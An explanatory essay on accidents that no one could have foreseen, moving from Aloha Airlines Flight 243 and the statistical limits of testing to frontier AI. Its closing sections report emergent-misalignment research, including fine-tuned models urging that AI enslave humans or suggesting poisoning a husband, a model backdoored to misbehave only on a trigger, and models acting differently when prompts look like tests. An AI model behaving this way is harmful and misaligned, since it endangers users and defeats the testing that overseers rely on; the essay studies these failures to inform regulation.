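# AI failures that no one could have foreseen, and how regulators should respond to them

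## What separates a careless failure from one that no one could have foreseen?

An epistemic accident is one caused by a technical assumption that people had good reasons to hold but that turned out to be false. The sociologist John Downer proposed the term in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) to distinguish these accidents from those caused by carelessness or ignored warnings. The difference matters to regulators because a fine or a stricter rule may correct a careless firm but does not correct a false belief that the firm, its competitors and the regulator all share. Regulators of artificial intelligence now face the same problem, since developers release systems whose behaviour they have tested but did not design in detail. The idea is also open to abuse, because a careless firm has every reason to say that nobody could have known.

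Downer developed the idea from an aviation accident, and the whole argument depends on what the engineers believed and why.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 left Hilo for Honolulu with 89 passengers and six crew. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, about 18 feet of the cabin's skin and supporting structure tore away behind the front door. Passengers in the first rows were left in the open air, still belted to their seats. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft to her death. The pilots made an emergency descent and landed on Maui. Eight other people were seriously injured, according to *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents.

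An airliner's cabin holds air at a higher pressure than the air outside, so its skin stretches slightly on every flight and relaxes on landing. Over thousands of these pressurisation cycles the metal fatigues, which means that tiny cracks form and grow. Boeing's designers expected that some cracks would form and planned to limit the harm they did. They bonded strips of metal, called tear straps, to the inside of the 737's thin skin at ten-inch intervals, dividing the fuselage into small panels. A crack running along the skin would turn when it met a strap, and a flap of skin would fold outwards. The cabin would lose pressure through a fairly small hole, everyone would notice, and the rest of the fuselage would hold.

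The designers expected the worst tear to come from a broken engine blade flying through the cabin wall. They tested for it by driving a pair of guillotine blades, each about a foot wide, into pressurised panels. The Boeing engineer James Maclin reports in *Performance of Fuselage Pressure Structure*, a review of the company's tests, that the panels often tolerated cracks up to 40 inches long, the length of two bays between the fuselage's frames.

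They also believed that fatigue cracks grow slowly, and that a crack too small to see would take years to reach 40 inches, so routine inspections would find it long before then. This belief and the faith in tear straps reinforced each other. *Boeing 737-200*, a case history by the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, explains that a cracked fuselage skin counted as damage that would be obvious. A flapping panel is hard to miss, so Boeing left the skin out of its programme of extra inspections for ageing 737s.

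Boeing tested for fatigue by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design-life goal, and no major cracks appeared. The Aloha aircraft had flown 89,680 times when its fuselage failed. It had passed the design goal but had gone through only about three-fifths of the cycles that the test section survived, so anyone who judged by cycles alone would have seen a comfortable margin.

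The cycles did not capture the effects of poor glue bonds, salt and age. On early 737s the skin panels overlapped by about three inches, and an adhesive in the overlap was supposed to carry the load from cabin pressure alongside three rows of rivets. The adhesive came on a cloth that workers had to keep at the temperature of dry ice until shortly before use. If moisture condensed on it, or if it warmed and began to cure too early, the bond was poor, and some patches never bonded at all. Moisture then crept between the sheets and corroded the aluminium, and the corrosion forced the sheets further apart. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent its working life on short flights through warm, salty air.

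As the glue failed, the rivets took over the load. Boeing had set the rivet heads flush with the surface, and their holes cut through the full thickness of the outer sheet, leaving a knife edge where stress concentrated. Cracks started at one hole after another along the row, a pattern engineers call multiple site damage. Each crack was small, hard to detect, and had to grow only a short distance to reach the next one. Investigators concluded that on Flight 243 a series of these cracks quickly joined into a tear too long for the straps to contain.

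Boeing tested a new section in a dry building. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA, concluded that the section probably did not crack because the bonds in its joints and tear straps were good to begin with. More cycles would not have helped much, because the engineers had already repeated, very thoroughly, the one kind of wear they thought mattered.

A later test was more realistic but, in a way, more misleading. Boeing took the rear fuselage of a retired 737 that had made 59,000 flights and cycled it until it cracked. Maclin reports that cracks appeared at neighbouring rivet holes and linked up across two bays, and then the skin flapped open and released the pressure safely, as the designers had intended. But Downer notes that this fuselage was properly bonded and had not been flying in Hawaii. The NTSB letter reports, as Downer does not, that Boeing had found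 multiple site cracking in a 737 rear section under test by October 1987, six months before the accident. So engineers knew by then that cracks could form in a row, but they misjudged what a bad enough row would do to the tear straps.

The experiment that would have shown them this came later. In 1989 and 1990 Boeing built two large rigs for pressurising curved panels, and its engineers made small saw cuts along a 737 joint to imitate multiple site damage. A joint without the cuts held until the crack was about 40 inches long, then opened in a flap that released the pressure safely, while a joint with the cuts burst when the crack reached only about 20 inches. Maclin thought the cuts represented a lot of damage, perhaps more than was realistic, but the straps were meant to prevent a burst.

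The NTSB found that the accident's probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage, so it is debatable whether the accident was unforeseeable. Downer focuses on the underlying problem that well-qualified people had tested a belief repeatedly and were still wrong.

### Negligence and three accounts of accidents

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken against a foreseeable harm. A harm is foreseeable if someone could reasonably have expected it, or harm of that kind, before it happened, even if no one predicted the exact details. An airline that skips an inspection it knows to be necessary is clearly negligent, because it could expect the harm and did less than it should have to prevent it.

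When sociologists began to study accidents seriously in the 1970s, they were less interested in blame than in how organisations miss things. The British sociologist Barry Turner examined a series of disasters and found that people had missed or discounted warnings before each one. He called such events failures of foresight. These failures may involve negligence, but they need not. Downer points out that Turner thought the warnings were often very hard to act on in practice. But Turner's account rests on the assumption that the warnings were there, so a better organisation could in principle have used them.

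In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small, ordinary faults sometimes combine in a way that no one could predict. His main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves and cut off cooling water. Backup valves that should have helped were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck, and its indicator misled the operators about its position. Part of the reactor core melted. Stuck valves and faulty lights are common in plants, and before the accident nothing marked these faults as a warning.

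Perrow thought "normal accidents" were more likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. By "normal" he meant inevitable given enough opportunities, not common. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that are unfamiliar or hard to see. In a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads fast and automatically, leaving people little time to step in. A university is complex, but a crisis in one department does not quickly spread to the others. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but its sequence is simple enough to follow. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow did not count Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as normal accidents.

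Aloha 243 fits Perrow's account badly. One major part failed, from a cause that engineers had studied for over a century. Perrow called this kind of failure a component failure accident, and he held that sufficiently rigorous testing and inspection should prevent it. Downer objects that engineers can test as carefully as anyone could ask and still be wrong, because their tests reflect the same understanding of the world as their designs. He therefore adds a third category, the epistemic accident.

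Downer says the Aloha case is meant more to illustrate the idea of epistemic accidents than to prove it. The argument is that some accidents result from false beliefs about how a technology works, and even the best-supported belief might be false, so some accidents will come from beliefs that people had good grounds to hold. This seems right, but it shows only that epistemic accidents exist, not how many there are. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, are avoidable.

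A belief held on good grounds when a regulator approves a design can also become indefensible twenty years later. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, suggests that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was at least partly epistemic, since the plant's flood defences reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them. Yet he concedes that seismologists may have known better by the time the tsunami arrived, and that the case for calling the accident epistemic is weaker if the plant's operators should have kept up with the research.

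### Normal and epistemic accidents compared

Nobody can reliably foresee either normal or epistemic accidents. Downer compares the two on five properties, and this is the only one they share.

| Property | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone foresee it? | No. Small faults can combine in too many ways. | No. The false belief looks as sound as the true ones. |
| What makes it likelier? | Complexity and tight coupling | Innovation that outruns theory and experience |
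| Will it recur? | Hardly ever in the same form | Probably, until someone corrects the belief |
| Does it challenge engineering theory? | Rarely | Yes |
| Does it teach engineers much? | Little beyond the general lesson that coincidences happen | Yes. They can correct the theory and the tests. |

The second row shows why Downer worries about new technology in particular. Engineers who build with a new composite material give up decades of research and service experience with aluminium, even though a composite panel is a simple object that Perrow's theory gives no special reason to fear. Aloha is a slightly awkward illustration, since the 737's skin was aluminium, a very familiar aircraft material. Downer takes the accident as a sign that even old materials can still behave unexpectedly. The joint also mattered, because the failure required aluminium, a troublesome adhesive, a particular shape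 of rivet hole and sea air, a combination engineers had never tested.

According to Downer, engineers did not rethink valves after Three Mile Island because they already knew that valves stick. The Aloha Airlines accident changed their understanding of how cracks spread through a fuselage, so they then knew what to look for on other aircraft.

### Why recurrence matters most to a regulator

For a regulator, the most important row is the one on recurrence. The exact sequence of faults at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years of operation, so a rule against it would add very little safety. On Perrow's theory, the only complete protection against normal accidents is not to build certain systems at all. After an epistemic accident, by contrast, the same mistake remains in every other machine of the same design, and those machines are all still in use.

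The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. On 10 January 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The wreckage was under the sea, and investigators could not establish the cause. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets, modified them to address the causes engineers could think of, and resumed flights in March. On 8 April, a second Comet broke up after leaving Rome for Cairo, killing 21 people. This time the Comets stayed on the ground while investigators worked out the cause. Downer explains that the square windows had concentrated stress at their corners, where fatigue cracks had started.

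Downer argues that if the Aloha aircraft had vanished into the Pacific, others would have failed in the same way. Later inspections support him, because once inspectors knew what to look for, the FAA received reports of cracks from across the fleet, well beyond Aloha's own aircraft. The regulator ordered new inspections and repairs. In 1998, ten years after the accident, its *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* required makers of new designs to show, with full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread multiple site damage would not occur within the aircraft's design service goal.

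There has been at least one near miss since Aloha, although Downer says there has never been another incident like it. In December 1998, a Delta technician working on a Boeing 727 happened to notice two cracks nearby in the lower skin. They were part of a single 20-inch crack, which had formed when small cracks at a row of fasteners linked up. According to the FAA, no inspection for this kind of cracking was mandatory at the time. The lesson from Aloha had been applied to one part of one aircraft model sooner than to other parts and models.

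Regulators can reasonably say that nobody could have known about a danger only until somebody has had a fair chance to learn from the first failure caused by the same false belief. In his later essay, Downer discusses a genetically modified bacterium that killed wheat plants in laboratory soil, a danger that standard tests in sterile soil would not have revealed. He writes that if a future bacterium ruined the world's soils because regulators still had not tested for that effect, the catastrophe would be a failure of foresight, and quite possibly negligence, rather than an epistemic accident.

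### How developers make and test a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with roughly random numbers and have the model predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. With enough repetition, the model becomes able to translate, write software and answer questions. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and by rewarding outputs that people or automatic graders score highly, so that it follows requests, works through long tasks and refuses certain things. Before release, they run evaluations, which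 test what the model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer system or whether it misleads its users. They may also add safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Then they offer the model to the public through an app or a paid connection, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the training procedure, but they don't write instructions for each task or situation. The model's behaviour results from training and depends on billions of numbers that no one can read the way a programmer reads code. When a developer says that a model will refuse a dangerous request, the main evidence is usually that it refused such requests in tests.

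## Why can testing not reveal every way a system will fail?

No number of passed tests proves that a system will never fail, because testers try only a sample of the situations it will meet. The sample may miss a rare failure or leave out a condition that matters in use, as Boeing's fatigue tests left out salt air and bad glue. Engineers can sometimes avoid sampling by analysing the program itself, but mathematicians have proved that no single method of doing so works for every program.

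### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. Statisticians therefore ask how large p could be before a clean run of n trials would count as a surprise, and by convention they usually draw the line at a probability of 5%. The borderline value of p satisfies:

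(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, or even zero, but the trials alone don't give the tester good reason to say so.

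If a developer runs 100,000 test conversations with an AI model and finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the public then holds a billion conversations a day with the model, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion test conversations without a harmful answer, and someone or something would have to judge every answer correctly.

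Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that a modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the requirement comes to roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 340 years for a thousand.

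In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a target of a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester with one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years to see it fail, and a tester with 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

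Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if someone with no earlier opinion of a system watches it run without failure for a time T, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is T/(T + t). This is one half when t equals T, so anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion. An observer who starts with a good opinion of the system can watch for less time, but then the conclusion rests almost entirely on that opinion. In one of their examples, a tester who has time for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must already expect close to a million before the test begins.

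Using tests to find and fix faults makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and take longer to find. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is to run the program for a long time again.

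Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure records of six programs, generously assuming that the early rate of improvement would continue. Even then, testers would have needed between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find just the last fault that had to be removed to reach their target.

The exception is a system that is rarely used but can be tested quickly. If it receives only one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that reaching the same target takes 16 days. The number of trials relative to the number of real uses matters, rather than the time that passes. Developers can run many copies of an AI model at once, and very quickly, but their customers can too, so the number of real uses may also be large.

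### How far must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

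That is the most favourable case, because even a very good car will eventually kill someone. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet must drive 11 billion miles for the developer to have a good chance of showing it, which takes about 500 years. If they are 5% safer, the fleet must drive 215 billion miles, which takes nearly 10,000 years. The evidence is weakest when a new system is only slightly better than what it replaces, because small improvements are harder to detect.

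Real fleets have since become much larger than 100 cars. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports that the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, have driven 271 million miles without a driver. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's lowest figure, which applies only to a record with no deaths. More importantly, Waymo drove those miles in service. Kalra and Paddock's answer still holds because they were asking what a developer could show before offering the cars to the public.

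### The problem of relevance

Every figure so far depends on the trials resembling real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. The same operating system may crash often at one site and hardly ever at another, and they knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another.

The statistics are valid only if testers draw their cases at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real surroundings, the method for judging each result must be correct, and the future must be like the past. These conditions are hard to meet even for a controller with a few sensors. The developer of a chatbot would need to know what the public will ask it, including people who deliberately try to get past its safeguards.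 Passing a test made up of ordinary conversations does not show what those people will find. A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

Even if testers overcame these practical difficulties, they could never be sure that a test reproduces every feature of the world that matters. Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. Downer explains that the number of features that might matter is potentially infinite, while testers can control only a finite number. They have to choose which ones to control, and they rely on a theory of how the system works to do so. This makes testing partly circular, because engineers test a theory under conditions that the theory helped them pick. Boeing's engineers, for example, believed that fuselages wore out because of repeated pressurisation, so they tested a fuselage by pressurising it repeatedly.

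Testers also can't solve the problem by including everything, because a test is useful partly because it differs from the world. Flight tests carry no passengers, and researchers measuring a metal's strength in a laboratory keep out moisture and impurities so that they can compare samples. Testers have to omit some things, and this is a mistake only when one of them turns out to matter.

Downer's main example is the engineered bacterium mentioned earlier. In the late 1990s a German company altered *Klebsiella planticola*, a common bacterium that helps dead plants decompose, so that it turned plant waste into alcohol. Farmers would be able to sell the alcohol and spread the leftover sludge on their fields as fertiliser. Researchers in Oregon noticed that the sludge still contained live bacteria. When they added the sludge to soil where wheat was growing, the wheat died within two weeks. The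 bacterium had interacted with other organisms in the soil in a way that killed the plants. The American regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had used sterile soil, which contains no other organisms, in its initial tests.

In 2001 the lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, told a royal commission in New Zealand that the EPA had approved field trials and that the bacterium might have spread around the world and destroyed crops. A group of scientists replied that the EPA had never formally approved field trials, that one of her citations was wrong, and that her claims went beyond her published evidence. Ingham withdrew the claim about approval, corrected the citation and accepted that her fears went beyond what she had observed. Downer still thinks her fears were reasonable, because the EPA's usual methods suited chemicals better than living things and its other required tests would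 not have revealed the danger either.

The worldwide catastrophe is therefore speculation. The example still shows that a test in sterile soil cannot detect harm that works through soil organisms, however many times someone repeats it. The omission is less clearly excusable than Downer suggests, because other organisms are an obvious feature of soil and a regulator assessing a soil bacterium might have been expected to consider them. The problem of relevance explains why some omissions are unavoidable, but it does not excuse every omission.

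Experience in aviation suggests that wrong assumptions about the world cause more accidents than poor checking does. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to requirements that did not deal properly with some hazard, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. They call this case egregious, and engineers can certainly imagine a faulty sensor, but more testing against the same requirements would not have helped.

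### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Tests cover only a sample of a program's possible inputs, and no general method can examine a program and determine how it behaves on all of them. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

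The proof relies on a result by Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If a perfect checker existed for the property "never prints a password", it could be used to decide whether any program P stops. We could write a new program that first runs P silently and then, if P stops, prints a password. The new program would print a password exactly when P stops, so the checker's answer would tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P, so a perfect checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other property of this kind.

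The theorem rules out any single method that works on all programs, but engineers can still verify software. They usually care about one program, and they can often prove what they need to know about it. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and rewrite their code until the checker can handle it. The theorem also concerns programs with unlimited memory and time. A program that adds two eight-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so a tester can try them all.

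A frontier model is also bounded in this sense. Its parameters are fixed, and it carries out a finite calculation when the prompt and answer are limited in length. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't show that verifying such a model is impossible, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. The practical obstacle is the number of possible prompts. If a model recognises 100,000 different words and pieces of words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 100 pieces long, and no one will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them. A proof that covered them all would have to use some structure in the model that makes its behaviour predictable, and it would need an exact definition of a harmful answer.

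Littlewood and Strigini note that even a valid proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, Boeing could have proved that tear straps would stop any crack in its mathematical model of a fuselage. If the model had assumed sound glue, the proof would have been valid, but the aircraft would still have torn open.

### What testing does establish

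Testing is good at finding common failures and measuring how often they happen. Car crashes are far more frequent than deaths, so measuring the crash rate takes much less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles and human drivers 4.06 times. Nobody could have measured the death rate as precisely from the same driving, because 50 million miles would produce only about 0.5 deaths at the human rate.

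Tests can also support moderate claims about reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic trials without a failure are enough to support that figure. To make plants safer than that, the guidelines required separate safety mechanisms, so that a plant's safety never depended on the software alone.

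Civil aircraft regulators handled the same difficulty differently. Their software guidelines set no numerical limit on the probability of errors, because no available method could confirm that a product met one. The regulators instead asked for good engineering practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance that the one-in-a-billion target implies.

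Airliners nevertheless have an excellent record, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is because engineers have other evidence besides tests. They examine how a system works and how it was built, which gives them reason to believe that it has few faults or none. If the examination leaves them 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours of testing without a failure justify expecting about 10n more, where someone with no other information could expect only n. If a regulator also limits how many copies go into service at first, a test of feasible length may be enough for the first year. But the tenfold gain depends on understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby think that this is not currently possible for systems that learn their behaviour from examples. Confidence in those systems therefore has to depend more on tests.

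### Backups that fail together

Engineers usually build a very reliable system from less reliable parts by using redundancy, which means including spare parts that can take over when others fail. Redundancy also seems to offer a way round the limits of testing, because engineers can test how often one part fails and then calculate how often two will fail together. For example, if each of two parts fails once in 10,000 flights, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 100 million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that calculations like this allow aviation regulators to demand, and claim to verify, a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

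Multiplying the parts' failure probabilities to get the chance that all of them fail is valid only if the parts fail independently. In June 1982, all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean after the aircraft flew into a cloud of volcanic ash, which clogged them. The industry had considered this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The engines restarted only after the aircraft had glided down out of the cloud. Ordinary wear would make the engines fail independently, but ash could stop them all at once, and no one had considered it.

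The problem is worse with software because identical copies contain the same mistakes. In June 1996, the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for the system to handle and shut down. The backup that was meant to take over ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up 39 seconds into its first flight.

Engineers try to prevent failures by having separate teams write different versions of a program, but these versions still tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions made mistakes on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong,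 the next is more likely to get it wrong too. Using different versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict.

It is very hard to find out how much less reliable a redundant system is when its versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that run once a second, each failing once in a million runs, in a system that fails when two of them are wrong at once. The chance of failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions are independent, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they are not. To place a real system between those figures, testers have to count how often two versions fail together. If such failures are as rare as they need to be, counting them takes as long as the test that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary. In another of their examples,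 two versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence implies, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

Extra parts can also add dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8%. With four, it rises to about 3.9%, because the additional engines are more likely to explode than to be needed.

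Copies of a single AI model all have the same parameters, so they are more like Ariane's computers than like a 747's engines. A second copy may catch a random slip by the first, but it may well miss an error that both learned in training. A model from another developer is a better check, though the two may have learned from much of the same text. A regulator who multiplies their failure rates together is assuming that the models fail independently, which nobody has measured.

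## What makes frontier AI models especially likely to surprise their makers?

Developers of frontier models have much less theory and service experience to draw on than aircraft engineers do, so on Downer's account their models should be especially prone to epistemic accidents. He admits that there is no straightforward way to measure how innovative a design is, but one rough guide is how often competent people are wrong about what a technology will do. They have often been wrong about frontier models. Twice in 2025, researchers found that a little extra training changed a model in ways that developers had no good reason to expect.

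### Emergent misalignment

Companies often adapt a general model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual expectation that fine-tuning changes how the model does that job and little else. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, found that fine-tuning can also change much of what the model does outside that job.

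The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They had trained a model on examples of people choosing a gamble over a guaranteed sum, and the model then described its own approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although no such words appeared in the examples. Next they fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time, on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. Nothing in the data marked the code as flawed.

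The new model wrote insecure code, as the researchers expected, and when they asked it to rate the security of that code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched human values, at 40. Curious, they asked for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. Then they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and some of the answers were malicious. The model said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

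The researchers then varied the training data to see what caused the misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that training on secure code written for the same requests caused none. Neither did the same insecure code when the user had requested it for educational purposes. Training on 500 different examples of insecure code had little effect, while 6,000 had a strong one. Models trained on lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, also gave malicious answers.

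A developer who ran the obvious test on the insecure-code model, asking it for something dangerous, would probably have been reassured. The researchers compared it with "jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused far more of those requests than they did, yet it gave more malicious answers to innocent questions. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger. That model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked many ordinary questions without discovering the problem.

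Experience with similar models would not have helped much either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and smaller model, showed the effect less often. GPT-4o mini, a scaled-down GPT-4o, didn't show it unless the researchers asked for code. An engineer who breaks a small steel beam learns something about a large one, because theory explains how strength changes with size. Developers had no comparable theory for predicting GPT-4o's behavior from tests of GPT-4o mini.

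### What the experts expected

Accident investigators usually have to guess what experts would have said beforehand, but Betley's team surveyed experts before publishing its results. The team gave AI safety researchers who had not seen the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real outcomes as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, described the survey online, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

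Evans soon needed the survey, because people were saying that the result was obvious. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. Mowshowitz thought most of these people were misremembering what they had believed.

The survey is much better evidence than anyone's memory, but it has weaknesses. The Decoder does not report how many researchers took part. Someone can also find an outcome very surprising and still think it worth an afternoon of testing, so the ratings do not show that a careful developer would have had no reason to check for it.

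The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Domingues and colleagues cite research from 2023 onwards in which fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A firm that fine-tuned a model in 2024 could therefore have expected that its safeguards might weaken, but it had no such reason to expect that training on bad code would lead the model to recommend poisoning a husband. Colin Fraser, one of the commentators Mowshowitz quotes, had predicted that altering some of a model's preferences would disrupt others in unpredictable ways, but said he was still surprised. The survey shows that the particular harm was hard to foresee, but provides little evidence about whether the general weakening of safeguards was.

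### How far has anyone explained it?

Once someone has explained a surprise, others can foresee similar ones. The leading explanation of emergent misalignment comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first reproduced the effect by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then looked for what had changed inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and artificially strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of them strongly controlled misbehaviour. They called the most effective one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o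 misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

On this account, a model learns during its original training to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. A villain might give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model more villainous in general. That would also explain why training on insecure code written for a class did not have this effect, since helping a teacher isn't villainous.

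Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four smaller models whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated these features and found stories about villains and domination, much as the persona account would predict. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that an AI model had written from the same material did. So the form of the text matters as well as its subject, and it is not clear why.

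Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think the idea of a persona is a mistake. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the model is generalising from its training data in a predictable way. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure how far apart two prompts are. Using the model as it was before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts that lay closer tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the researchers rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by about half.

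The distance measurement is impressive because it needs only the original model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well its answers would score afterwards. But the distance in Li and colleagues' main result depends on the training prompts, not the answers. Betley's harmless control used the same prompts as the harmful dataset, with secure code in place of insecure code, so the distances would be identical for both. The method can therefore help a developer work out which questions a harmful dataset will affect most, but it can't show that the dataset is harmful.

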